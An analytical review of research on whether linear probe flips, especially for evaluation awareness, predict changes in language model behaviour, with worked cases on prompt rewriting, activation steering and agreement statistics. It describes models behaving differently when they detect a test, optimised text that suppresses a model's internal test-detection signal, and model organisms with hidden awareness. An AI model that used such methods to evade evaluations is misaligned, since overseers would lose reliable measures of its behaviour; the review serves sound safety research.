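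Duplicates are a smaller problem for text edits. If the copies are exact and the edit really changes the concept, both copies change, so the probe flips and the model responds. The cosine is still zero, but the correlation across text edits is 1. The probe and the model respond differently only if an edit can change one copy without the other. For example, if one copy depends on the opening instructions of a prompt and the other on the wording of the final question, rewording the question could flip a probe that reads the second copy while the model goes on using the first.

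### The model represents the concept but does not use it

A model trained to predict all kinds of text is likely to represent many properties of that text, and any one behaviour probably depends on only a few of them. Suppose a model represents whether a prompt uses British or American spelling, and this affects the spelling of its reply but not whether it refuses. Changing "colour" to "color" throughout the prompt would change this representation and flip the verdict of an accurate spelling probe, but the refusal rate would stay the same. The probe and the edit would both have worked, so a better probe would not remove the mismatch.

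In "the boy with the keys locks the door", only "boy" determines the form of the verb. In an early draft of *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) hid the verb in sentences like this one and trained probes on BERT's final-layer activations at that position. A probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was 99.4% accurate. A second probe, for whether the noun just before the verb ("keys" here) was singular or plural, was 88.4% accurate, even though that noun has no bearing on the correct verb form. BERT preferred the right verb 98.6% of the time, so it can't have relied much on that noun. Replacing "keys" with "key" should usually flip the second probe's verdict and leave BERT's choice of verb unchanged.

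Tucker, Qian and Levy's result for the question-answering model also fits this explanation. However, they trained their probes without dropout, so it is hard to rule out that the model used another copy of the information.

A model can also start or stop using a concept during training. The forum post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* cites Anthropic's remark, in its system card for Claude Mythos, that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model responds to users). A probe might therefore still detect a feature after the model has stopped using it for a given behaviour. Evidence that a feature drives behaviour in one version of a model may not apply to the next.

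### The edit crosses the boundary where there are no normal examples

A probe's training examples occupy only part of the space of activations. Elsewhere the probe still gives a score, with no data behind it.

In another invented example, the activations have two entries. Tests cluster around (2, 0) and ordinary requests around (−2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0 classifies 99% of them correctly. The smallest edit that flips its verdict on a typical test moves the activations just past (1.28, −0.96), which is 1.2 from the centre of the tests and 3.4 from the centre of the ordinary requests. The probe now labels the input an ordinary request, although its activations are much closer to those of the tests. Better weights would not entirely solve the problem. With (1, 0), the smallest edit ends just past (0, 0), halfway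 between the clusters, where there are few examples of either kind. A good boundary runs through the gap between two groups, so an edit that stops just past the boundary will usually stop in the gap.

A model's later layers learned to process activations that come from actual text, so it is hard to predict how they will respond to other activations. A change to the activations may flip the probe's verdict without affecting the model's behaviour, or it may shift that behaviour in a way that has little to do with the concept the probe detects.

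Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, examined how often flips end up near real examples. They took networks that turn images or text into vectors, kept those networks fixed, and trained linear classifiers on the vectors. From each example, a search moved the vector in small steps towards the second most likely class. It stopped when the predicted label changed, or when it ran out of steps, and it could not go beyond a fixed distance from the start. They estimated how far each example was from the boundary as

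|g| / (‖∇g‖ + ε),

where g is the gap between the scores of the top two classes, ∇g is its gradient and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a linear probe this is practically the s/‖w‖ derived above. To measure support, they used the distance to the 20th-nearest real example of the target class. A flip counts as supported if it ends in a region with enough such examples nearby, and as unsupported if it does not.

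The study found both supported and unsupported flips. But the rate of supported flips closely followed the rate of all flips across the datasets, so the study doesn't show that most flips are unsupported. Chest X-rays had fewer supported flips and more searches that found no flip. Distance to the boundary predicted a search's outcome better when combined with support.

The search may have been gentler than one that looks for the highest probe score, because it stopped as soon as the label changed and stayed close to the original vector. A search that keeps the highest-scoring rewrite need not stop near the boundary. Gemou and colleagues also note that an edited vector may not match activations that any text can produce, a problem that rewritten prompts avoid. They studied only whether the classifier's label changed, not what a language model went on to write.

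Two equally accurate probes on the same activations can have very different flip rates. Gemou and colleagues fitted a linear classifier several times on the same vectors with the same training procedure, changing only the random starting weights. For film reviews encoded by BERT, accuracy was the same to two decimal places, but the share of searches that succeeded in changing the label differed by as much as 33 percentage points. For film posters and plot summaries, one pair of encoders gave a range of 59 points while accuracy varied by only 2. Some of this variation probably arose because training stopped early. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single best solution, which training to convergence should reach from any starting point. The choice of penalty would still matter, since Gemou and colleagues found that changing it moved the boundary closer to or further from the data, and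 flips were less frequent when the boundary was further away.

### Checking what an activation edit has changed

When an activation edit has no effect on behaviour, the model may not use the concept, or the edit may have failed to change the concept properly. When behaviour does change, the edit may also have altered something else. Canby and colleagues proposed measuring both problems with validation probes, which are trained on separate data and not used to make the edits.

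*Completeness* is how thoroughly the edit changed the target property. For an edit that is supposed to replace one value with another, such as singular with plural, the formula reduces to the probability that a validation probe gives to the new value. *Selectivity* is how well the edit left another property alone:

selectivity = 1 − d/m.

Here d is the total variation distance between the validation probe's outputs before and after the edit (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), and m is the largest possible distance from the output before the edit. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of C and S, 2CS/(C + S).

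Suppose that after an edit the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. For a property that should have stayed the same, the probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. Then d is 0.3, m is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.63. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is 0.74 here and is low whenever either one is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness, and therefore its reliability, is close to zero.

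In the published version of their paper, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) report that every method they compared showed a clear trade-off between completeness and selectivity. One possible reason is that an edit of length L along w also moves the activations along the direction of any other property, by L times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Unless the directions are at right angles, a stronger edit disturbs the other property more. The researchers also found that nonlinear edits were almost always more reliable than linear ones. In the early draft, linear edits ranked higher in the later layers, so it would be unwise to rely on rankings quoted from it.

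Their other main finding was that more complete and more reliable methods had a greater effect on the model's behaviour, so a null result from an incomplete edit is weak evidence that the model ignores a concept. In the draft, the behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and a model that does this well almost certainly uses the subject's number. The finding may not extend to concepts such as whether a prompt looks like a test, which the model may not use at all.

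One could also make the edit without a probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* with a method called HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention). They argue that a probe imposes its own boundary, which may not match how the model uses a property. HDMI instead uses the model's raw scores for possible next words. To change a subject from singular to plural, it moves the activations in the direction that most increases the score of "are" minus the score of "is". In the final layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output weights.

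Subtracting the score of "is" changes which edit works best. Khorasani and colleagues prove that an edit which only tries to raise the score of "are" achieves a fraction cos θ of the best possible gain in the gap between the two scores, where θ is the angle between the output weights for "are" and those weights minus the weights for "is". The same relation holds for the probe. The cosine can be negative, in which case the edit raises the score of "are" but raises the score of "is" by more.

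They compared HDMI with three methods that use a probe or a similar classifier. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of a trained probe, and AlterRep moves the activations to the other side of a linear classifier's boundary. The table gives their results for subject number in sentences from Wikipedia. The first three columns of figures are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the last is for the much smaller Pythia-70M.

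| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Reliability, Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The PGD and FGSM rows show that a flip can be largely specific to one probe. These methods try to change the verdict of a probe for subject number. A second probe for the same property, trained on different sentences, gave the intended value an average probability of only 0.54 or 0.58, when guessing would give 0.5. Some of the shortfall could come from edits too small to flip even the first probe. AlterRep's completeness of 0.95 shows that edits based on a classifier can carry over to another probe, although its selectivity was lower than HDMI's.

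On one set of sentences with displaced phrases, HDMI was less reliable in Llama than FGSM, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.96. The measurements depend on validation probes, which may themselves rely on surface cues. Canby and colleagues make the two measured properties independent in the validation probes' training data, but this does not protect against a cue that nobody has thought to measure.

The edits in a method like HDMI are designed to push the model towards a different word, so a change in the chosen word is not evidence that subject number normally drives the choice. The test is whether the output of a probe for subject number also changes, and in most of these grammatical tasks it did. The basic method also requires the behaviour to be a choice between known next words, such as "is" and "are". A refusal rate measured over long responses has no such pair of words.

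## A worked case: rewriting prompts so that they look less like tests

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety testing because a model that detects a test may behave differently during it, which would make the test results a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Xiong and colleagues tried to measure this effect with the search described earlier, which uses the probe to pick one of seven rewrites. They also recorded how models behaved before and after the rewriting, and found a large change. The cause is uncertain, because the rewrites may have changed more than how realistic the prompts looked.

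### From 371 role-plays to a change in behaviour

The prompts come from a public dataset in which a model plays a character who often has a reason to lie. In one, the model is an employee who has missed a deadline, and a strict manager asks why. Nothing in the scenarios is meant to convince the model that the situation is real, so Xiong and colleagues regard them as very test-like. Each prompt comes with an honest and a deceptive sample answer.

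Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rewrites. The researchers told it to compress the scenario into one conversational paragraph without labels or lists, and to end with the question in the narrator's voice, as in "what should I say when …?". They settled on seven rewrites because the average gain in probe score levelled off at about seven. The highest of several random draws also levels off as the number of draws grows, so the plateau doesn't show whether the gains came from the concept or from the probe's errors.

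The probe reads layer 23 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It had an AUROC of 0.816 in validation, and a prompt counts as deployment-like if it scores above 0.103. After the selection, a language model noted what each rewrite had changed, and the researchers checked all 371 rewrites by hand to confirm that the intent was the same.

They then gave the original and selected prompts to six models at temperature 0, which makes responses nearly deterministic. Three other language models compared each response with the sample answers and labelled it honest, deceptive or a refusal. On a random sample of 500 responses, the labels agreed closely with those of two human raters (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows how many responses received each label before and after rewriting.

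| Model | Deceptive | Honest | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 → 204 | 21 → 83 | 0 → 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 → 204 | 23 → 72 | 12 → 95 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 205 → 97 | 24 → 141 | 142 → 133 |
| GPT-4.1 | 234 → 147 | 54 → 73 | 82 → 150 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 342 → 258 | 21 → 50 | 7 → 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 291 → 281 | 49 → 54 | 31 → 36 |

Xiong and colleagues report that, averaged over the six models, honesty rose by 12.63 percentage points, deception fell by 25.49 and refusals rose by 12.82. Across all the responses, deception fell from 79% to 54%, honesty rose from 9% to 21% and refusals rose from 12% to 25%. In relative terms, deceptive responses fell by about a third, refusals doubled, and honest responses rose to almost two and a half times their original number. According to the abstract, Claude had the largest fall in deception, but the counts show larger falls for Llama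 and Gemini.

### A small change in the probe's score

The mean probe score rose from 0.056 to 0.073. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a 30% increase, but the score is an average of w·h over the tokens, and its zero has no special meaning. Adding a constant to every score and to the threshold would change the percentage without changing how the probe classifies any prompt. The mean score moved from 0.047 to 0.030 below the threshold, so the probe still classified the average rewritten prompt as a test.

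The share of prompts above the threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, or from about 55 prompts to about 98. No prompt can have dropped below the threshold, because the procedure keeps the original whenever no rewrite scores higher. So the probe's verdict flipped on about 43 prompts, a flip rate of 12%.

Behaviour changed much more often than that. Llama gave 146 fewer deceptive responses after the rewriting. Even if all 43 prompts that flipped had also lost their deceptive response, at least 103 others must have lost theirs without a flip. The same subtraction gives at least 41 such prompts for each of the other models except GPT-OSS 20B. The concordance is unknown because Xiong and colleagues don't report behaviour separately for the prompts that flipped.

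They could reply that the threshold is just a convenient cut-off, and that a prompt can become more realistic without crossing it. If so, larger gains in score should go with more changes in behaviour. The abstract reports such a correlation, but the paper gives no coefficient. Instead, it groups the prompts by their minimum gain, from 0.01 to 0.07, and plots a weighted rate at which deceptive responses became honest or turned into refusals. The rate rises with the gain, most clearly for Llama, Gemini and Claude, but stays flat for GPT-OSS 20B.

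This is weaker evidence than a correlation over individual prompts. Every prompt with a gain of at least 0.07 also belongs to all the groups with lower thresholds, so a few prompts with large gains can raise the whole curve. The mean gain is 0.017, so the top groups are probably small. The curve would also rise if more drastic rewrites both raised the score further and changed the task more.

### What else the rewrites changed

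The published examples suggest that the rewrite changed the task. In the original missed-deadline prompt, the manager questions Claude directly, and Claude stays in character and blames software problems, which the judges labelled deceptive. In the selected rewrite, a user says they missed the deadline and were tempted to blame something else, then asks what to tell the manager. Claude advises the user to take responsibility, which the judges labelled honest. The probe score rose from 0.066 to 0.121, which counts as a flip.

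This example counts as a success under the definition of concordance, since the probe flipped and the behaviour changed in the direction the study reports. But the first prompt asks for a line of dialogue from a character who wants to avoid blame, and the second asks for advice. A model could respond differently to these two requests even if it had no representation of whether it was being tested.

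Two other published rewrites follow the same pattern. A character who wants to spread rumours about a colleague becomes a user who asks how to subtly undermine her. An athlete lying to a sports committee becomes a user who admits to doping and wants help denying it. Both rewrites turn a role in a scene into an open request for help with a deception, which models often decline. All three examples have gains at least three times the average, so they may be more extreme than most. But the instruction to end with a question from the narrator applied to every rewrite.

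The labels may add to the problem, because the judges' instructions count a response as a refusal if it does not attempt an answer and instead refuses, deflects or discusses honesty. Advice about whether to lie is much more likely to discuss honesty than a line of dialogue is, so some of the added refusals could reflect the change from acting to advising. The high agreement with human raters doesn't rule this out, because the raters applied the same three categories.

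More realistic prompts produced less deception, which also fits the explanation that the models were just playing their parts in the originals. If models behaved better when they detected a test, which is the usual worry, deception should have increased. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to deception when they perceive a test, and that adversarial benchmarks may make them look less trustworthy than they are. Elsewhere in the paper they call benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds", which is hard to reconcile with this result.

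The best counterevidence comes from GPT-OSS 20B. Its responses barely changed under the same rewrites, so the switch from role-play to advice doesn't change every model's answers. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as a lack of evaluation awareness. But a smaller model might also be less inclined to talk users out of lying, in which case it would help with a lie as readily as it acts one out.

A comparison with rewrites that the probe had not selected would help separate these explanations. As a control, the researchers randomly perturbed sentences, which left 15.1% of prompts above the threshold, almost the same as the original 14.8%. However, they report only the probe's scores for these prompts, not the models' behaviour. The control also removes both Claude's rewriting and the probe's selection, so it can't separate their effects. If a random one of Claude's seven rewrites had reduced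 deception about as much as the highest-scoring one, most of the effect would be due to the instructions to the rewriter, not the probe.

The probe also uses the activations of only one of the six models, Llama. For the other five, its score is a property of the text and doesn't measure anything inside the model that answers. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may have a "home field advantage", and deception did fall most in Llama, but Gemini and Claude were not far behind. That could mean that these models recognise realistic prompts by similar cues, or that the rewrites altered the request in a way that most large models respond to.

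The paper's summary measure can't distinguish between these possibilities either. For each model, the "awareness elasticity" is

AE = (Σ T_ij w_ij / Σ T_ij) / 0.3,

where T_ij is the number of prompts whose response moved from label i to label j. The weight w_ij is 1 for a move out of deception and −1 for a move into it. Moving from refusal to honesty earns 0.5, and the reverse loses 0.5. The 0.3 is the relative rise in the mean probe score. Since every model received the same rewrites, the divisor is the same for all of them, and the elasticity ranks models only by how their behaviour changed. Llama scores 1.29 and GPT-OSS 20B scores 0.09, but calling this difference awareness assumes the explanation that the study was meant to test.

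### Whether the probe reads context or format

Even if the task had stayed the same, a higher probe score would show that a prompt seemed more realistic only if the probe measured realism. Devbunova tested such probes with a 2×2 design that varies context (evaluation or deployment) separately from format (benchmark or casual).

Three of the four groups are the benchmark questions, the chatbot users' messages and the recast messages described earlier. The questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The language model DeepSeek-V3 recast the messages, leaving out those that wouldn't fit. For the fourth group, casual evaluation prompts, Devbunova took the opening turns of conversations in MuTual, a dataset for testing whether models can follow a dialogue.

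She trained her standard probe only on the benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, where context and format always go together. She trained a second probe, her paired probe, on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual openings | User messages | Recast user messages |
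|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

If the four groups count equally, the standard probe is right 51% of the time, close to the 50% scored by the invented probe, whose verdict always followed format. Results were similar at the other layers. Devbunova also found that DeepSeek had sometimes filled in answers while rewriting messages. Before she removed those answers, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluations, so a minor flaw in the rewrites had hidden much of the format effect.

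The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because its training and test prompts come from the same four sources, so it could do well by learning to recognise MuTual's dialogues and DeepSeek's style. The MuTual openings are also shorter than the other prompts, and the opening line of a dialogue contains little to mark it as a test, so the standard probe's 0% on this group is a less serious failure than it appears. Neither probe classified any of 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as an evaluation, although these are test prompts too. The study covers only linear probes and one model with 8 billion parameters.

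The 94.5% figure may not apply directly to Xiong and colleagues' probe, because that probe was trained on different data, which Nguyen and colleagues call the Simple Contrastive dataset. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) prints examples from this dataset. They are multiple-choice questions about whether the model knows it is being tested, each paired with a "yes" and a "no" answer. Both sides of such a pair have the same format, so the probe had less opportunity to learn format as a shortcut. It may still respond to format, though, and the rewriter's instructions were largely about removing formatting.

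A further objection is that some of the probe's apparent errors may not be errors. Devbunova labels a recast user message as deployment because of where it came from. But the model receives only a multiple-choice question, and might reasonably represent it as a test. A probe that classifies the prompt as an evaluation would then be wrong about its origin but right about what the model represents. Deciding whether the probe has erred requires other evidence of how the model represents the prompt.

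### Asking the model for its own verdict

Singh and Chaudhary obtained such evidence by asking six small models whether a text came from a test or from real use, and why. The models were Gemma 3 in three sizes, two versions of Phi-3, and Llama-3 8B. A larger model then sorted their reasons into categories.

In the three smallest models, at least 90% of the reasons were about the layout of the task or artificial-looking details such as placeholder names. In the two largest, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, that share was 60 to 66%, and about a third of the reasons were instead about a known benchmark or an inference that someone was checking the model's abilities. A separate analysis of which tokens affected the verdict gave a similar result. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium.

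These results partly support both sides. Small models seem to use format to identify tests, so a probe that follows format may be tracking something the model uses to make that judgement. The decline with size makes it riskier to generalise from Devbunova's 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter model that Xiong and colleagues probed. But Singh and Chaudhary tested no model of that size, and caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect the computation behind its answer.

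They then tried to reverse the verdicts on 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as evaluations. A language model rewrote the prompts to sound like real use, with the help of phrases that had pushed verdicts towards "deployment". They also steered the activations away from the evaluation direction in four layers. Rewriting alone reversed an average of 48.2% of verdicts, steering alone 27.0%, and the two together 70.58%.

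Singh and Chaudhary call the last figure a behavioural flip rate, but the only behaviour it covers is the model's answer when asked whether a text comes from a test. They did not measure whether the models became more or less honest, or refused more often. The figure therefore can't count as a second case of behaviour changing with a probe's verdict, alongside the fall in deception that Xiong and colleagues found.

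The measure also favours the method. The rewriter was told to remove the signs of a test, so a model that judges the new text by its appearance ought to change its verdict. The helpful phrases came from an analysis of how words affected the two Phi-3 models' verdicts on nearly the same question. The experiment compared rewriting and steering only with each other and with their combination, so it doesn't show how many verdicts an unrelated rewrite or a random steering direction would have reversed.

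The forum post *rephrasing reduces eval awareness* tried rephrasing on mathematics benchmarks. It says that asking the model directly is a brittle measure, and it leaves open whether rephrasing would reduce known cases of deception or sandbagging.

### Pushing the internal signal down with fluent text

A search over seven rewrites puts little pressure on a probe, and a larger one might expose a gap that the smaller one leaves hidden. Mody, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Targeted Activations*, went much further and optimised the text of a prompt token by token to suppress an evaluation-awareness signal. They worked with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In general terms, their method looks for a text x that minimises

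a(x) + λ c(x).

The first term, a(x), is the strength of the internal signal when the model processes x. The second, c(x), measures how improbable the text is under the model, and so penalises gibberish. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts, and a range of values was tried. Once the optimisation is finished, anyone can paste the text into a prompt, even without access to the model's activations.

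Mody and colleagues defined the signal in five ways, including a difference of average activations, like Nguyen and colleagues' probe, a single neuron, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many parts, few of them active at once). The signal fell to a z-score of about −7, meaning about seven standard deviations below its reference average. They could also switch off the autoencoder feature completely with little effect on other features.

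As a control for the difference of averages, though, they ran the same optimisation on a random direction, which has no connection to evaluation. The signal along that direction fell just as far, and the model's behaviour changed just as much. Heavily optimised text evidently affects a model in many ways at once, so a change in behaviour after the signal falls is not evidence that the signal caused it. There is no equivalent comparison for Xiong and colleagues' much gentler rewrites.

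A second experiment kept a real evaluation passage in the prompt and optimised only the text in front of it. The signal fell again, but the model became slightly more likely to judge the passage an evaluation. This is the first failure described at the start, except that the behaviour moved in the wrong direction. Here too, the behaviour is the model's verdict on a text, not its honesty or its refusals. Both models are also far smaller than most of those in the rewriting study.

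Mody and colleagues also searched the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text, and found passages that suppressed the difference-of-averages signal about as well as the optimised prompts did. If the signal were normally distributed, a z-score of −7 would occur about once in 800 billion passages. So if the z-score is relative to ordinary text, the signal probably has a much heavier tail than a normal distribution, which is when a large search over edits does the most harm.

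### Whether models mention the test

Reading a model's output is another way to find out whether it has noticed a test, since models sometimes remark on being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared such remarks with an internal signal in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

The probe direction came from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task and differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator. It separated prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from ordinary user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. At some other layers the AUROC was below 0.5. The pairs rule out the format shortcut in training, but MASK prompts and user messages also differ in topic, style and length, which could still affect the test result.

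Heidari and colleagues then collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. A language model scored each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting its behaviour strategically). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Across prompts, the absolute rank correlation between the probe's score and the awareness score was below 0.19 at every layer of every model. The researchers compared each model's strongest correlation with a demanding baseline, the best result from ten sets of random directions. The correlation was above the baseline for Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124), and below it for the other four models.

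The low correlations partly reflect how rare the remarks were. If a share p of responses score above 0 and all of those score the same, the rank correlation can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, where p is 5.3%, the ceiling is 0.39, so the observed 0.188 is about half the maximum. For Nemotron3-49B, where p is 0.17%, the ceiling is 0.07, so even a perfect probe would have seemed nearly useless. All the MASK prompts are also tests, so the comparison doesn't include the contrast the probe was built to detect. This probe is a poor guide to which test prompts will draw a remark, but the data are less informative about whether the probe and the remarks would agree across tests and ordinary use.

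Text edits can affect how often models mention a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), the model QwQ-32B showed awareness in 18.7% of its responses to a set of safety tasks when the prompts contained eight cues that suggested an evaluation, and in 1.0% without the cues.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how to train a model to put a marker in its answers to evaluation prompts and leave it out in deployment. The training uses responses from which an editor had removed every mention of being tested. The evaluation prompts keep their original benchmark wording and answer instructions, so even this deliberately trained behaviour might depend on the prompts' format.

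Steering experiments have had mixed results on whether a model's awareness of being tested, whether or not the model states it, affects the behaviour that safety tests measure. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that adding a vector to the activations of a specially trained model made it behave during tests as it would in deployment. However, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing this awareness did not increase the bias it measured.

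## Measuring whether probe flips and behaviour changes go together

Xiong and colleagues didn't report how often a probe flip and a behaviour change happened to the same prompt, which requires counting prompt by prompt. There doesn't seem to be a standard statistic for this when a probe has selected the edits. In statistics, "concordance" often means something else, such as two variables ranking a pair of cases in the same order. The agreement statistics that medical researchers use to check whether two doctors reach the same yes-or-no diagnosis are a reasonable starting point, because the problem is similar.

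### Counting the four outcomes

For each input, the researcher takes the selected edit and records whether the probe flipped and whether the behaviour changed. This gives four counts:

| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flipped | a | b |
| Probe did not flip | c | d |

With n inputs in total,

flip rate = (a + b) / n

concordance = a / (a + b)

difference = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d).

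The difference compares how often behaviour changed when the probe flipped with how often it changed when the probe didn't.

In a hypothetical study of 200 edited inputs, the probe flips on 180, a flip rate of 90%. Behaviour changes on 27 of those 180, so the concordance is 15%. Behaviour also changes on 3 of the 20 inputs where the probe doesn't flip, which is also 15%. In this sample, a flip therefore carries no information about whether behaviour changed, even though 27 edits changed both. The shared 15% could come from the rewriting itself or from random variation in the responses, and telling these apart requires separate control edits.

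A positive difference would also be weak evidence that the probe reads something that affects the model's behaviour, because the inputs were not randomly assigned to flip or not. The inputs that didn't flip may be short prompts that the rewriter could hardly alter. If the model's behaviour on them is also hard to change, the difference will be positive even when the probe reads nothing that affects that behaviour. A thorough search can also leave no unflipped inputs for comparison. In the earlier hypothetical search over 100 edits, practically every prompt flipped. If every prompt flips, c + d = 0 and the difference is undefined.

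Both measures also count changes in the wrong direction as "did not change". *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) deals with a similar problem by pairing harmful examples with minimally edited harmless versions and reporting both how often a model's two verdicts differ and how often both are correct. The difference between these rates is the share of pairs in which the verdict moved the wrong way. A study of concordance could add a third column for changes in the wrong direction.

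### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of inputs for which the probe and the behaviour either both changed or both stayed the same:

p_o = (a + d) / n.

Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance. As *Beyond kappa* explains, the correction uses the agreement one would expect if the two judgements were unrelated, which here is

p_e = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

and then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

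Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

In the invented study, raw agreement is (27 + 17)/200, or 22%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85, which is also 22%, so kappa is 0, and the low raw agreement doesn't show that behaviour changes are less common when the verdict flips. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and read high agreement as evidence that the two go together. If flips and behaviour changes each occur 95% of the time and are unrelated, raw agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and the concordance is 95%, but kappa is still 0.

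The table compares these two cases with two others, all invented.

| Case | a, b, c, d | Concordance | Difference | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, behaviour rarely changes | 27, 153, 3, 17 | 15% | 0 points | 22% | 0 |
| Same totals, closest possible link | 30, 150, 0, 20 | 17% | 17 points | 25% | 0.04 |
| Unrelated, both nearly always change | 361, 19, 19, 1 | 95% | 0 points | 90.5% | 0 |
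| Close link, few flips | 30, 10, 8, 152 | 75% | 70 points | 91% | 0.71 |

Raw agreement is 91% when the link is close and 90.5% when there is no link, so it barely distinguishes the two. Concordance has the same weakness in the two cases where behaviour rarely changes. It is 17% for the closest possible link and 15% for no link.

Kappa and the difference are both proportional to ad − bc, so they always have the same sign and are zero in the same cases, but they can differ greatly in size. When all 30 behaviour changes fall on inputs that flipped, kappa is only 0.04, because each of the 150 flips without a behaviour change counts as a disagreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that kappa tends to be higher when the categories are about equally common. Two studies with different flip rates could therefore report different kappas even if their probes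 were equally informative.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, which medical statisticians have long regarded as paradoxical. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes this to one outcome being very common. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, 90 show both a flip and a behaviour change, 5 show only a flip and 5 show only a behaviour change. Raw agreement is 90%, but kappa is −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares kappa with alternatives such as the AC1 index, which stays close to raw agreement in a case like this.

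AC1 may suit a hospital that wants to know whether two doctors give patients the same diagnosis, but it would be a poor choice for judging a probe. If probe flips and behaviour changes each occur 95% of the time and are unrelated, AC1 is about 0.90, even though knowing that the probe flipped doesn't help predict whether the behaviour changed. Kappa is zero in this case, which is closer to what the researcher wants to know.

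Another measure is how much the probe improves predictions of whether behaviour will change. In the study of 200 inputs, always predicting "no change" would be right 85% of the time, while predicting a change whenever the probe flipped would be right 22% of the time. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) scores explanations in a similar way. People and language-model judges predict a model's answers to altered questions, with and without the model's explanation, and the paper reports the gain in accuracy. The average gain was about 0.31 for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve.

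Karvonen and colleagues applied this kind of test to tools that read activations. An agent saw a model's transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools, such as a sparse autoencoder or a model trained to describe activations in words. For both models studied, agents with a tool predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. None of the tools was a linear probe for a single concept, so the result doesn't carry over directly to probes. But it suggests a demanding baseline, in which a probe flip has to predict behaviour better than a careful reader of the two prompts could.

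### How a threshold can hide a change

The 17% concordance in the table could occur even if larger score gains always went with larger shifts in behaviour. If the top 90% of score gains are enough to flip the probe but only the top 15% of behaviour shifts pass their threshold, 30 of the 180 flips count as concordant. A low figure may mean only that the probe is easy to flip and the threshold for behaviour is strict.

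Splitting any continuous measure into yes or no loses information in this way. *Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* gives the example of two identical continuous variables, which have a correlation of 1. If the variables are normally distributed and one is split at its midpoint, the correlation drops to 0.80.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a flip rate and an average shift can diverge. The researchers asked four models to recommend which of two patients should have priority for treatment and to state a probability for each. Patient A had a slightly better chance of success. They then added one sentence, for example that A had no dependents and B was a primary caregiver, and asked again. They recorded the mean shift in B's probability and counted a flip whenever that probability rose from 0.5 or less to above 0.5.

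Of all the combinations of model and attribute, DeepSeek V4 Flash with the caregiver sentence had the largest average shift, but the model flipped in only 19% of runs. GPT-5-mini had a smaller average shift and flipped in 81%. Gibson and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's initial probability for B was further below 0.5 in some conditions, so even a large increase often left it below 0.5. Describing B as an older adult tended to lower B's probability, but the flip rate for age was about zero because only crossings in B's favour count as flips.

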